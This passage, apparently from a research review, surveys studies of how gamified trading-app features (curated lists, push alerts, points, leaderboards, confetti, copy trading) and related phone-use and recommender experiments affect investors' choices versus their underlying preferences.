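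The researchers had no record of the list, so they estimated which stocks were on it from overnight price changes. Errors in that estimate should blur the comparison, but they are unlikely to create a jump exactly at the $300 million cutoff. The cutoff test is the best evidence from real accounts that a curated list changes what people buy. It measures choices rather than preferences, and the list probably works by directing attention, since it is hard to see why anyone would come to prefer companies worth slightly more than $300 million.

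### What happened to the stocks people rushed into

Barber and colleagues also followed stocks after surges in the number of Robinhood users who held them. They took the top 0.5% of increases each day, which gave them 4,884 surges, or about nine a day. The stocks rose 14% on average on the day of the surge. Over the next 20 trading days, they returned 4.7% less than the market.

The falls were larger after more intense buying. The shortfall over the following month averaged 1.8% when the number of holders grew by at least 10% in a day, and was 19.6% in the 45 cases where the number grew by at least 750%. This pattern fits the idea that a rush of buyers pushes the price too high before it drops back. The effect appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion, where a crowd of small investors can more easily move the price.

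The cutoff test shows that the list led some people to buy, and the returns show that joining a rush was usually a bad idea, but how much money customers lost because of the list is still unknown. The 4.7% cannot be attributed to the list alone, because the surges had many causes, including news and discussion on Reddit, and 73% of them coincided with surges of buying among retail investors in general. The figure also describes stocks rather than customers, and someone who bought early in the day and sold that afternoon may have made money. Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood customers as a group did not do reliably better or worse than standard models of stock returns would predict, since most of their holdings were not in these stocks on these days.

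### Alerts and borrowed exposure

A feature could also change how much risk people take on each trade. *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2020) uses records from a broker that sells contracts for difference (CFDs). With a CFD, a customer gains or loses the change in a stock's price without owning the stock. She can choose her leverage, which is the size of her position relative to the money she puts in. With a leverage of five, $1,000 gives her $5,000 of exposure, and a 1% fall in the stock costs her 5% of her money.

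In February 2017 the broker began sending push messages, many of which reported that a stock had moved by at least 3% that day. Each message went to only some customers, so Arnold and colleagues could compare people who got a message and then traded the stock within 24 hours with people who traded the same stock at the same time without one. Some people always use more leverage than others, so they also looked at each person's last trade before the message. This method is called difference-in-differences.

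Recipients raised their leverage by 0.19 more than non-recipients did. Arnold and colleagues describe this as 19 percentage points, which sounds larger than it is. On a stake of $1,000, it adds $190 of exposure. A typical investor's leverage varied by about 1.5 between trades, so the message's effect was roughly an eighth of the usual variation. The effect was stronger in men than in women, and in younger people.

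The main weakness of the comparison is that the broker chose who got the messages. It was more likely to message people who had recently looked up the stock, and those people may already have been planning a bold trade. The effect remained when Arnold and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those who had never traded the stock, and again with only those who had not looked it up in the previous week. They also reran the analysis as if the messages had gone out one, two or three days earlier and, as expected, found no effect.

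These checks suggest that the messages probably changed people's choices, though Moss's alerts are stronger evidence because everyone who held the stock got them by default. The leverage comparison is also limited because it covers only people who traded. If a message mostly prompts people to trade when they already feel like taking risks, it could raise average leverage without making anyone more willing to take them.

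The study comes somewhat closer than the others to testing for a change in preferences, because it can follow individual customers across stocks. If a message gave someone a greater taste for trading, they should trade other stocks more too. The messages led to about one extra trade in the stock they mentioned for every 70 sent, but had no detectable effect on trading in other stocks over the following day. This suggests that the messages shifted customers' attention to the stock mentioned.

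Recipients used higher leverage than other customers in the weeks after a message, but they had also done so before it, so this difference alone doesn't show that the message caused a lasting change. A single message is also little exposure compared with a year of messages, which could have a different effect. We can't estimate how different from these results.

Arnold and colleagues found no effect of messages on the average return per trade. They point out that this measure leaves out the cost of trading more often, which can add up over time.

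The broker's choice of recipients doesn't show that a system had learned whom to influence. A learning algorithm might well pick people who had recently looked up the stock, but an employee could easily write the same rule by hand.

### Game-like updates and bug fixes

These results concern alerts and lists, so they provide little evidence about game-like features such as points or confetti. Yelagin (2025), in *Three Essays in Gamification, Innovation, and Cybersecurity*, tried to measure the general effect of game-like features by studying 142 of them that 17 major U.S. brokers added to their apps. He concluded that the features lowered retail traders' returns and made those returns more volatile.

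LeCompte's *Stock Trading as a Game* reports that an earlier version of the study covered 1,419 app updates between 2018 and 2021. Yelagin read the developers' notes to separate game-like updates from bug fixes, then compared retail trading after each. Bug fixes are a sensible comparison because they also require a new version of the app but give people no new reason to trade. Retail traders' cumulative return was 28% lower after the game-like updates.

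However, the label "game-like" is broad. Kovbasyuk (2024), in *Gamification of Stock Trading*, a discussion of the paper, quotes Yelagin's rule for finding candidates, which counted an update as potentially gamified if its description mentioned design, colors, fonts, notifications, referrals, rewards or leaderboards. Some of these changes, such as new fonts and price alerts, have little to do with games, so the results may describe redesigns of all kinds more than games.

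Yelagin found that these updates made retail traders trade more intensively but did not increase their number, which makes it less likely that the updates worked by attracting many newcomers. Kovbasyuk points out that the mix of traders could still have changed over time, with younger or less sophisticated people joining later.

A broker fixes a bug when someone finds it, but can save a redesign for a busy market or an advertising campaign, either of which could also affect trading. Like Moss, Yelagin identified retail trades from their prices, so he couldn't see which broker's customers had made them. Moss could look for a jump within minutes of an alert, but people install an update over days and may take longer still to notice what is new. Yelagin's results suggest a treatment effect on choices, though a selection effect or a coincidence of timing could account for some of it, and they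 don't include a test of preferences.

The rest of the market did better after the updates, as spreads narrowed. Yelagin attributes this to less "toxic" retail orders, meaning orders less likely to come from someone who knew more than the market maker. If game-like features bring in more uninformed trades, market makers gain from those trades, and a broker can expect a share through payment for order flow.

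### Comparing one app with another

Unlike Moss and Yelagin, Britain's FCA had access to individual customers' records at several trading apps. *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025) analyzed trades made between November 2021 and November 2022 and linked 63% of the investors to their credit files. The FCA published this study of account data alongside its review of trading-app firms.

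They graded each app as low (none or one), medium (two to four), or high (five or more) by counting its digital engagement practices. Counting is simple and hard to manipulate, but it gives every feature equal weight, so an app with one very effective alert would rank below an app with five features that did nothing.

The median customer of a high-feature app made seven times as many trades as the median customer of a low-feature app. Customers of high-feature apps also opened the app more often, including at night, and earned lower returns. Gathergood and colleagues found that, after adjusting for demographics, these customers were 4.8 percentage points more likely to lose more than 2% of their net income over the period.

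But nearly all the difference in returns came from two products, cryptoassets and CFDs, which only high-feature apps sold in this sample. On apps that offered both, 38% of investors held at least 90% of their portfolio in them. Bitcoin lost more than two-thirds of its value over those thirteen months, for reasons unrelated to the apps' design.

This has two possible explanations. The features may have encouraged people to buy risky products they would otherwise have left alone, in which case the features do harm through those products. Gathergood and colleagues had suggested this explanation in advance. Or people who wanted crypto may have gone to the apps that sold it, and those apps happened to have more features. We can't tell which explanation is right because the sample included neither an app that sold crypto with few features nor one with many features that sold only ordinary investments.

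Customers of high-feature apps were also younger and more often male, with lower incomes and smaller portfolios. They were more likely to be in financial distress than customers of low-feature apps, though less likely than the population as a whole. Statistical adjustment can account for age and income, but not for how much someone enjoys risk, because the records didn't include it. Gathergood and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that the features cause losses.

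Selection could explain a large part of the FCA's sevenfold gap. In *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, a randomized online experiment, 70% of the difference in trading between gamified and plain platforms came from which people chose each platform, and 30% came from the gamification. We can't apply that split to the FCA's gap because the platforms, products and people were different, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole gap to design.

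Not every comparison favored the low-feature apps. On those apps, 13% of portfolios were completely undiversified, compared with 9% on high-feature apps. Among portfolios worth at least £5,000, the shares were nearly equal, at 3% on low-feature apps and 4% on high-feature apps.

Gathergood and colleagues also built an experimental index of "potentially problematic engagement", modeled on measures of problem gambling, to identify excessive or erratic trading. Customers of high-feature apps were almost twice as likely to show signs of it. Some of this comes from the products, since crypto trades around the clock and people often buy and sell CFDs within a day. However, people with high scores had more large losses even after the researchers allowed for both products. This result links the trading behavior to losses, but it doesn't link any particular app feature to that behavior.

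The FCA's data are therefore consistent with a treatment effect, a selection effect or both, and we can't tell from them how large each effect is. They record customers' choices rather than their preferences, because the researchers did not follow customers who moved to a plainer app.

An earlier FCA survey found a similar association. In 2022, Hayes and colleagues questioned 3,000 customers of five firms. Customers whose apps had more features of concern traded more often and were more likely to own products that might be too risky for their risk appetite. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it also cannot show whether the features changed customers' behavior or whether customers who already behaved this way chose those apps.

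People who own riskier investments than they say they want seem to have changed their choices but not their preferences. If apps had given them a taste for risk, we might expect their stated appetite to have risen along with the risk they took. This is only a hint, because people may be slow to notice or admit that their tastes have changed.

### What if the alternative is gambling?

Whether an app harms someone also depends on what she would do without it. She might hold a low-cost index fund at a plainer broker, but Gathergood and colleagues raise the possibility that some customers of high-feature apps would otherwise gamble online, where people lose money at a far higher rate. Those customers might be better off with the app, even with its prize draws and confetti.

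The argument is strongest for people who use the app to buy and hold shares, since shares tend to rise over the long run while a casino keeps a cut of every bet. It is weaker for the products behind most of the poor returns in the FCA's data. In *The Gamblification of Investing*, Newall and Weiss-Cohen (2022) reviewed the evidence and agreed that investing is usually a much better way than gambling for the average person to make money in the long run. But they found that this advantage does not hold for high-frequency stock trading or high-risk derivatives, so someone who gives up roulette for highly leveraged CFDs may not gain much.

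It also matters whether trading replaces gambling or adds to it. Trading records can't show which, because they contain only what people did on the app. A useful study would link them to bank statements and check whether payments to gambling companies fall after someone opens a trading account.

Either way, the possibility makes a selection effect more plausible. If many customers already have a taste for gambling when they join, their heavy trading is not evidence that the app created that taste.

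### Daily traders who feel they have failed

In a 2026 survey, the Institute for Family Studies, an American research group, asked people how they feel, which trading records don't show. Finance Magnates' *The Metric Brokers Use to Track Engagement Also Tracks User Demoralisation* reported that men who trade stocks every day were about twice as likely as men who trade less often to be demoralized, meaning they felt they had failed. Among daily gamblers, 66% were demoralized, a far higher share than among occasional gamblers.

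The finding is evidence against treating frequent use as proof that customers are getting what they want. A broker that judged satisfaction by counting trades would rank the daily traders among its most satisfied customers. But many people do things often without being happy about their lives, and the survey compares men who trade at different rates, not men who use different apps. So it can't show that game-like features are to blame, though some commentary on it suggests they are.

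The feeling of failure could easily come before the daily trading. A man who thinks he has fallen behind may start trading daily because he sees no other way to catch up. Finance Magnates mentions both financial pessimism among young investors and app design as explanations. Trading losses could also cause the feeling of failure, or unemployment could cause the feeling and also leave more time to trade. The survey shows neither a treatment effect nor a selection effect, and it measured a feeling rather than a preference. To find out which came first, researchers would need to survey the same men before and after they started trading daily.

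## Randomized experiments on simulated trading apps

Unlike the FCA's account data, an experiment can separate a treatment effect from a selection effect, because the researchers decide who uses which app. If they assign the versions at random to enough people, each group will have about the same mix of ages, incomes and appetites for risk. The groups will also match, on average, in traits that nobody measured, which adjusting trading records cannot achieve. If one group then trades more, either the feature caused it or chance put keener traders in that group, and the researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

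Regulators can't randomly assign people to real brokerage accounts, so they have built imitation trading apps and paid people small sums to use them for a few minutes. Brokers can get better evidence because they run A/B tests on real customers trading their own savings, and the Ontario Securities Commission has urged regulators to collect the results. As long as brokers keep those results private, experiments on imitation apps provide the best public evidence of what most individual features do.

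### Points worth a twelfth of a cent

In 2022 the Ontario Securities Commission gave 2,430 Canadians $10,000 each in play money to invest in six invented stocks. The stocks followed the past prices of real small, volatile technology companies. Participants could trade without fees between each of seven simulated weeks. Half of the participants took more than twelve minutes to finish. Everyone earned about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on the final value of their portfolio.

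A control group traded on a plain app. A second group used the same app but received 100 points, worth a twelfth of a cent, for every purchase or sale. Someone who traded every stock at every opportunity would have made about eight cents from points. People with points made 25.5 trades on average, compared with 18.4 in the control group, an increase of 39% after adjusting for differences such as age and income. The seven extra trades earned the average person about 0.6 of a cent.

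The money can hardly explain this. Perhaps people enjoyed collecting the points, or they may have taken them as a hint about how to play, since in an unfamiliar game it is reasonable to assume you're supposed to do whatever scores points. That would be a change in belief, and it might be weaker in a real account, where customers know they are there to make money. Free trading also helped. The points group ended with portfolios about as valuable and as diversified as the control group's, but the simulation left out the spreads and fees that make frequent trading expensive.

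A third group saw a list of three "top traded" stocks, which changed each week. They made 18.9 trades on average, about the same as the control group, but the listed stocks accounted for 50% of the value they traded, compared with 44% in the control group. This agrees with what Barber and colleagues found in real accounts, where a list changed which stocks people bought. The effect could well be larger on a real app, because people in the experiment had only six stocks to choose from and would have noticed the listed ones anyway, whereas a real list picks a handful out of thousands.

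### Tips from other users

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited* reports a second experiment, from 2024, in which 3,509 Canadians traded on a similar app. This time the researchers chose stocks to promote each week, some to buy and some to sell, and tested different ways of promoting them.

Some participants saw a social feed with four invented posts a week from other users. In one post, a user whose stock was falling was "going to get out while I can". These participants put 12% more of their trading volume into the promoted stocks than the control group did. Another group, who could see and copy the trades of a user presented as a high performer, put 18% more into the promoted stocks. A table of how many users had bought and sold each stock had no such effect, even though it showed at least 1,000 buyers or sellers for the promoted stocks and no more than 600 for the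 others.

The table's failure is surprising because the top-traded list had worked two years earlier, and both show what other people are doing. The list singled out three stocks, while the table included all six and left users to find the popular ones. If that explains the different results, lists work mainly by drawing attention to particular stocks, and knowing that others are buying them matters less. But the two experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible guess.

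The feed and the copied trader also did well early on. Anyone who followed the promotions correctly made money until the second week, after which gains and losses alternated. A participant who kept following may have wrongly concluded that the source was good at picking trades, in which case her own preferences need not have changed.

The last group saw a leaderboard comparing their weekly returns with other users' returns. They made 2.5 fewer trades than the control group, or 14% fewer, although the Ontario Securities Commission had thought that leaderboards might increase trading. Perhaps a ranking by returns gives people near the top a reason to leave a winning portfolio alone. A ranking by number of trades might increase trading, but the experiment didn't test one.

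### Twenty alerts in five minutes

The largest experiment comes from the FCA, and some of the researchers also worked on the study of account data. Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024), in *Digital engagement practices*, recruited 9,140 people in Britain, about half of whom used trading apps. Each received 50 pence in real money, displayed in the app as 10,000 experimental pounds, to invest in six companies' shares and three funds. The market then ran for five minutes, each representing a year.

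Trading was a mistake in this market. Every investment had the same expected growth of 4% a minute, and its price moved unpredictably around that trend, so switching between investments could not raise a participant's expected return. Each trade after the first allocation also cost 2% of its value. Meanwhile, participants could earn a penny for every short code they copied out on a separate screen. Their best plan was therefore to invest everything at the start, according to their risk tolerance, and spend the rest of the time copying codes.

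The alerts were far more frequent than Robinhood's alerts for 5% price moves. A new one appeared every 15 seconds, or about 20 times in five minutes, and stayed on the screen for 10 seconds. They also appeared during the typing task. A typical alert began “Is it time to buy or sell?” and then named a company whose shares had recently gained. The alerts covered only company shares, which carried medium or high risk, and not the low-risk funds.

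In the prize draw, participants received 1,000 points after their first allocation and then had a 70% chance of another 1,000 each time they bought something. More points gave them a better chance of winning £10, but with so many participants, the draw was worth only about a tenth of a penny to each. The other two features were prices that flashed red or green as they moved, and a leaderboard of the best returns from an earlier pilot that participants could try to climb.

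| Feature | Change in number of trades (control group: 13.6) | Change in share of trades in the riskiest investments (control group: 36%) | Share of final portfolio in the riskiest investments (control group: 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | +1.5 (11%) | +3.5 percentage points | No significant change |
| Prize draw | +1.6 (12%) | +2 percentage points | No significant change |
| Leaderboard | +0.6, not significant | No significant change | No significant change |
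| Flashing prices | None | No significant change | No significant change |

The alerts made people trade the riskiest shares more, but didn't leave them with more of those shares at the end, so they must have been both buying and selling them. We would expect this if the alerts mostly drew attention to certain shares. Someone with a new taste for risk should also want to hold riskier investments, and on average these people did not. The prize draw's effect is harder to explain by attention, because the draw didn't point to any particular investment.

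The features also had effects that trade counts don't capture. People in all four groups typed between 8% and 25% fewer codes than the control group, so even the flashing prices kept them watching. People in the prize-draw group gave up an average of at least a penny in typing income for a draw worth a tenth of that. No group did more research into risk scores and past performance, and people with flashing prices looked them up 10% less often.

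None of the features significantly reduced returns from trading, but this is weak evidence that the extra trading was harmless. Each extra trade lowered returns by about 0.1 percentage points, and luck made returns vary so widely (the standard deviation was nearly 29 points) that the effect of one or two trades would be almost impossible to detect.

Gathergood and colleagues also compared how different groups reacted. People with low financial literacy, who answered at most one of three basic questions correctly, responded more strongly than others to flashing prices and the leaderboard. In this group, the leaderboard did raise trading significantly. Women increased their trading more than men in response to alerts and the prize draw. People under 35 ended up with riskier portfolios than the control group with every feature except flashing prices.

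The result for people under 35 is the most worrying, because it is the only sign that a feature affected what people chose to hold, and many new app users are young. But it needs to be replicated, because with six personal characteristics and four features to compare, one or two differences per outcome would look significant by chance. The literacy result is somewhat firmer because it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. The result for women shouldn't be taken as a general claim about who is easily influenced, since Arnold and colleagues found that push messages raised leverage more in men.

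### Separating the app from its users

Random assignment, which most experiments use to remove the selection effect, can also help measure it. In *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, Philipp Chapkovski, Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican compared a plain trading platform with one with "hedonic" features, such as confetti and achievement badges, which are meant to be fun. Nearly 1,000 people took part, according to the University of Toronto's article *Research shows gamified investment sites have risks for novice investors* (2024).

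On real apps, the people who get confetti are mostly those who like it. An experimenter can separate the effects of preference and platform by assigning some people who like confetti to a plain platform and some who don't to a gamified one. The platform is then responsible for any extra trading on the gamified version among people with the same preference, while any difference in trading between people with different preferences on the same platform comes from the people themselves.

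The gamified features raised trading volume by 5.17%, and people who preferred the gamified platform also traded about 12.5% more than those who preferred the plain one. Suppose someone who prefers the plain platform makes 100 trades there. Someone who prefers the gamified platform would make about 112.5 trades on the plain one and about 117.7 on the gamified one. If both use the platform they prefer, the gap between them is 17.7 trades, of which 12.5 (71%) come from who the customers are and 5.2 (29%) from the design, almost exactly the 70/30 split that Chapkovski and colleagues report.

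This reading of the 12.5% is an inference from the arithmetic. Gathergood and colleagues instead describe the figure as the effect of gamification on people who like gamified platforms, which fits the published split less neatly. If the inference is right, attributing the whole gap to confetti and badges would overstate their effect more than threefold.

The design can still be responsible even when the selection effect is this large. People with lower financial literacy were more likely to prefer the gamified platform, so confetti could attract inexperienced traders to one place while barely changing how each of them trades. A broker earns the same from a customer who arrived keen to trade as from one who became keen later. But the broker's A/B tests would probably miss the benefit of attracting keen customers if they covered only existing ones.

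### One alert, opposite reactions

Chapkovski and colleagues also tested alerts about price trends. In an early version of the experiment, which Gathergood and colleagues describe, the price of a virtual asset changed every five seconds, and an alert appeared after three moves in a row in the same direction. Earlier moves did not predict later ones, so the right response was to ignore the alert. Some people did, but others expected the price to turn around, so they sold after alerts about rises and bought after alerts about falls.

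The published results are more favorable to alerts, at least for some users. People with accurate beliefs about how prices behaved learned better with alerts, while people with mistaken beliefs made more of their usual mistakes. *Research shows gamified investment sites have risks for novice investors* reports that investors prone to the disposition effect were nearly 32% more likely to sell after an alert about a price rise than without one, and nearly 38% more likely to hold after an alert about a fall. More knowledgeable investors were nearly 36% more likely to buy after an alert about a rise.

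An average can hide reactions like these, since one group's purchases may offset another's sales. The reactions also suggest that alerts get people to act on beliefs they already hold. If so, better information should change how people react, and it would be a mistake to treat the trades as evidence of what they prefer. Khapko recommends improving financial literacy so that investors are less easily swayed. That might help with alerts, but it is less clear that it would help with points, because the people who traded for a fraction of a cent may have known how little it was worth.

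### Trophies, confetti and copying in Strasbourg

Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican combined confetti with badges, so the 5.17% doesn't measure the effect of confetti alone. Broihanne (2023), in *Gamification and Copy Trading in Finance*, came closer to isolating that effect in a laboratory experiment with funding from France's financial regulator. She gave 366 students in Strasbourg €22 each and had them make 16 investment decisions. Each time, students chose how much of their money to put into a risky asset, which gained 6% or lost 4% with equal probability. The rest stayed in a safe account that earned nothing. Students kept what they had at the end, on average €23.90.

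The first four rounds were the same for everyone, and then the features appeared without warning. One group saw messages such as “Good job!” and falling confetti. Other groups won trophies with no cash value for the amount in either their risky account or their safe one. Some students saw only their own trophies, while others also saw how many the rest of the group had won.

Trophies for risky investing raised the average share of money in the risky asset by 1.4 percentage points when they were private and 3 points when others could see them. Trophies for safe investing lowered it by 4.1 points when private and 2.8 points when visible to others. Broihanne concludes that badges can nudge people to take more or less risk and that confetti has no effect.

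The contrast between trophies and confetti is less sharp when both are compared with the control group. Students in that group, who saw no features, also cut their risky share, by 2.1 points. Relative to that change, private trophies for safety lowered risk-taking by only 2 points and public ones by 0.7. Confetti raised it by 2.9 points, close to the 3.5 points for private risk trophies. The confetti group had also invested more than the control group before seeing any confetti, 57% compared with 50%, which shows how uneven random groups can be when each has only about 50 people. The experiment therefore somewhat supports the idea that badges steer people, but it can't rule out a small effect of confetti.

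Copy trading had a much larger effect. After every four rounds, students in this group learned who had earned the most over those rounds and could copy that person automatically for the next four. Their average share in the risky asset rose from 56% to 66%, while the control group's fell from 50% to 47%. Only about one student in five chose to copy at any point, but those who didn't copy also took more risk.

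The ranking may explain this. When a gamble pays off half the time, the top earner over four rounds is likely to be someone who bet heavily and got lucky. Showing that person to everyone makes heavy betting look like skill. A cautious investor would almost never appear at the top, even if she had made the right choice for herself.

Designers can also use these tools for better ends, as the safety trophies were meant to show. In a third Ontario experiment, more than 4,000 Canadians built hypothetical $10,000 portfolios from eight stocks, and the researchers found modest improvements in diversification, according to Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions*.

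### Which features moved people, and why confetti may be overrated

People responded most reliably to features that rewarded trading directly (points and the prize draw) or pointed to something specific to trade (alerts, short lists, the social feed and copy trading). Flashing prices and leaderboards held people's attention without reliably making them trade more, and one leaderboard made them trade less. A broker that kept whatever raised trading would adopt points and alerts and drop the returns leaderboard. The 11% increase from the FCA's alerts is smaller than the 25% jump Moss found after Robinhood's alerts, but Moss measured the minutes right after a message, while the FCA measured a whole session.

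The size of the effects depended heavily on the experimental conditions. Points raised trading by 39% in Ontario, while points with a prize draw raised it by 12% in Britain. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the 2% fee in their experiment may explain the gap. British participants also had another way to earn money, while the Canadians could only trade. If fees do discourage trading, the move to commission-free trading may have strengthened the effect of reward features.

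There are good reasons to expect confetti to have little effect on trading, even though it became the symbol of the debate, probably because it is easy to see and mock. It falls after a trade, so it can only influence later trades, through mood, memory or habit. It also doesn't tell people what to buy, whereas an alert arrives before a decision and names a stock. If Robinhood showed confetti only when customers did something for the first time, as the company maintained, most customers saw it a few times at most. People may also get used to it.

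An earlier experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican suggests that celebration could matter more when it appears while people are still deciding whether to sell and celebrates holding on. As Broihanne describes it, 605 people held a virtual asset whose price kept rising until it crashed to zero at a random moment, and they had to decide when to sell. In the gamified version, confetti fell when the price passed certain levels, badges rewarded people for holding on, and messages in the style of a Reddit forum encouraged them. People took more risk in this version, especially when the asset was volatile and when they knew little about finance. However, the badges and messages may have caused most of the increase.

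### What small stakes and short sessions leave out

The stakes in most of these experiments were tiny. A participant in the FCA study who traded badly could lose a few pence, so she had less reason to resist an alert than someone with her savings at risk. The pace was also unrealistic. Control participants averaged 13.6 trades in five minutes, or one every 22 seconds, and people who trade that fast may respond to almost anything on the screen. Both problems could make the effects larger than they would be in real accounts.

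Other limits work in the opposite direction. Someone who keeps a trading app for three years will see far more alerts than the 20 in the FCA's session, and the app will probably combine them with lists, celebrations and messages from friends. The FCA and Ontario researchers tested each feature separately, so they could not tell whether several features together have a larger effect than their separate effects added up. They also could not tell whether the features persuade people to open an account or deposit more money, because every participant had already agreed to take part and received a fixed sum. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for a real broker, but the experiments are strong evidence that some of these features can change choices.

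These experiments are much weaker evidence about preferences. In the Ontario, FCA and Strasbourg experiments, the features stayed in place until the end, so nobody could observe what people did once they were removed. The researchers could have removed the points after the fourth simulated week and counted trades in the remaining three. If the extra trading had stopped at once, that would have suggested that the points had not created even a short-lived habit, let alone a taste for trading.

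The experiment with the crashing asset came closest to such a test, because participants played both versions and the order varied. The difference in risk-taking between the versions was 3.5 times as large for people who played the gamified version first as for those who played the plain version first. If the gamified version had made people more willing to take risks in a lasting way, the difference should have been smaller for those who played it first, because they would have kept taking extra risk in the plain version. Instead, their extra risk-taking seems to have faded once the confetti and badges were gone. But the order may also have mattered because people who started with the plain version had already settled on a way to play before the confetti appeared.

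## Experiments that test for lasting change in what people want

No published trading study seems to have measured people's appetite for risk before they started using a feature, taken the feature away, and measured again weeks later. Some trading studies have done part of this, and researchers in other fields have run stronger tests on phone use, social media and chatbots.

### The nearest tests in trading

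Two German banks launched phone apps in 2010 and 2013 for customers who could already trade by computer. The banks recorded the device used for each trade. *Smart(Phone) Investing?* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) uses these records to compare purchases that the same person made in the same month on different devices. A purchase on a phone was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be a lottery-type asset, meaning a cheap, volatile one with a small chance of a very large gain. The average likelihood for these customers was 12%.

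After customers started using the app, their trades on other devices also became slightly riskier, as we would expect if they had developed a new taste for risk. If they had simply saved their riskier trades for the phone, their trades on other devices should have become safer. But customers chose when to start using the app, and some may have downloaded it because they were already becoming bolder.

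One bank released its app for iPhones and Android phones at different times, and the release dates were unrelated to customers' taste for risk. When Kalda and colleagues compared customers before and after the app became available for their type of phone, nearly all the carry-over disappeared. The only clear change was a shift toward assets with a chance of an unusually large gain. This comparison could miss a small effect, since many customers didn't start trading by phone as soon as they could. Still, it suggests that a selection effect explains much of the carry-over.

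The closest thing to a before-and-after test of risk tolerance is an Italian experiment. Iannotta, Hartinger and Agasisti (2026), in *Pop-ups Pay Off*, asked 704 students how willing they were to take risks, then randomly assigned two-thirds of them to play a 20-round trading game with a starting stake worth €3. Half the players saw pop-ups about pitfalls such as overtrading. Two weeks after the game, the players' stated willingness to take risks was no different from that of the control group, which hadn't played. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

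Players who saw the pop-ups put about 4 percentage points more of their money into risky assets during the game than players who didn't, though the evidence is only suggestive. They also learned more about investing, so a better understanding of risk could explain their riskier choices without any change in preference.

However, Iannotta and colleagues built their game to teach people about trading, not to make them trade more, and it had no confetti or prize draws. About a third of the students assigned to play dropped out, compared with under a quarter of the control group, so the players who remained may have been unusual. The experiment shows that a short trading game needn't change people's stated appetite for risk, but a year of using a commercial app could have a different effect.

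### When the rewards stop

A licensing lapse created an accidental test of game-like rewards when it forced a Latin American bank to turn them off in its app for 50 days. The app had given customers prize-wheel spins, raffle tickets and scratch cards for logging in, paying bills and repaying loans on time. Palazzolo and Blanchard report in *Game Over?* that logins fell by 20%, bill payments in the app by 18% and on-time loan repayments by 31%. They worked with Flourish Fi, which provides engagement systems to banks and benefits from evidence that rewards work.

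*Game Over?* reports that the declines grew over time and were larger among newer customers. A customer who logged in only for the prizes should have stopped as soon as she knew there were none. The gradual decline suggests that habit kept some people logging in for a while, though others may have been slow to notice the change. Most logins continued, but people have other reasons to check their bank accounts, so this doesn't show that the rewards had created a lasting wish to use the app. The rewards seem to have stopped for everyone at once, so the researchers had to estimate what customers would have done if the rewards had continued.

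GitHub, a site where programmers work on code together, used to show how many days in a row each programmer had been active. It removed these counters without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared activity before and after the change and found that programmers abandoned long streaks. Anyone who had come to value working every day could have continued without the counter, so the finding suggests that the counters had not lastingly changed what many of these programmers wanted.

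### Paying people to put down their phones

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song designed an experiment to separate two reasons people might use their phones a lot. One is habit, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, where she uses the app more today than she would have chosen in advance.

Their model represents habit as a stock of past use that affects how much a person enjoys using the apps now. If *x* is her use in one period and *s* is her stock at the start of that period, her stock in the next period is ρ(*s* + *x*), where ρ is between 0 and 1. The closer ρ is to 1, the longer past use affects her. If she cuts back for a few weeks, her stock shrinks, and she should keep using her phone less for some time after her reason for cutting back has gone.

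A 2020 experiment used software to record how much time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, which suggests that the money had not worked only as an incentive.

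The change lasted at least six weeks, but it looks more like a fading habit than a new preference. The difference shrank by more than a third from one three-week period to the next. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would be under two minutes a day after another twelve weeks. If preferences had really changed, we would expect the difference to level off well above zero, but six weeks is too short to know whether it did.

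To test for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People who are happy with how much they use their phones have little reason to block their own apps tomorrow, so the limits are good evidence of a meta-preference that conflicts with what people do every day.

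According to the model, eliminating self-control problems would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. That is more than double the measured 22 minutes because using the apps less today also weakens the habit tomorrow. The larger figure is less certain because it depends on assumptions such as habits fading at a constant rate.

People also knew about their habits but barely acted on that knowledge. Participants correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their use even after the money stopped. But when they learned three weeks ahead that they would be paid, they cut back early by only 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully take habit into account. If the same is true of trading, telling customers that an app is habit-forming may do little to help them.

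The researchers varied payments and limits rather than the apps' features, so this experiment doesn't show that the apps' design created the habit. Habit can also reflect learning that benefits the user, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out in a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026).

### Ratings and recommendations

A displayed rating can change how much people say they like something. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people in a laboratory an artificially high or low rating for a television program and presented it as a recommender system's prediction. After watching, people who had seen a high number rated the program higher than people who had seen a low one.

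This could be a small change in preference, if people partly construct their liking for a program when asked about it, as Kanwal and Tran suggest. Or people may have been unsure what rating to give and treated the displayed number as a reasonable starting point. The participants gave their ratings right after watching, so we don't know from this experiment whether they would have sought out similar programs a month later. The result is still a problem for recommender systems that learn from ratings, because their own displays may have influenced those ratings.

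Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, tested beliefs more directly on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They randomly varied which films the site recommended to each user and asked users what they expected of films they hadn't seen, so they could compare recommended films with other films for the same person. Recommending a film made people more likely to watch it, and the effect was larger than simply drawing their attention to the film would have produced. Recommendations also changed what people expected of the film, and those expectations helped explain what they watched.

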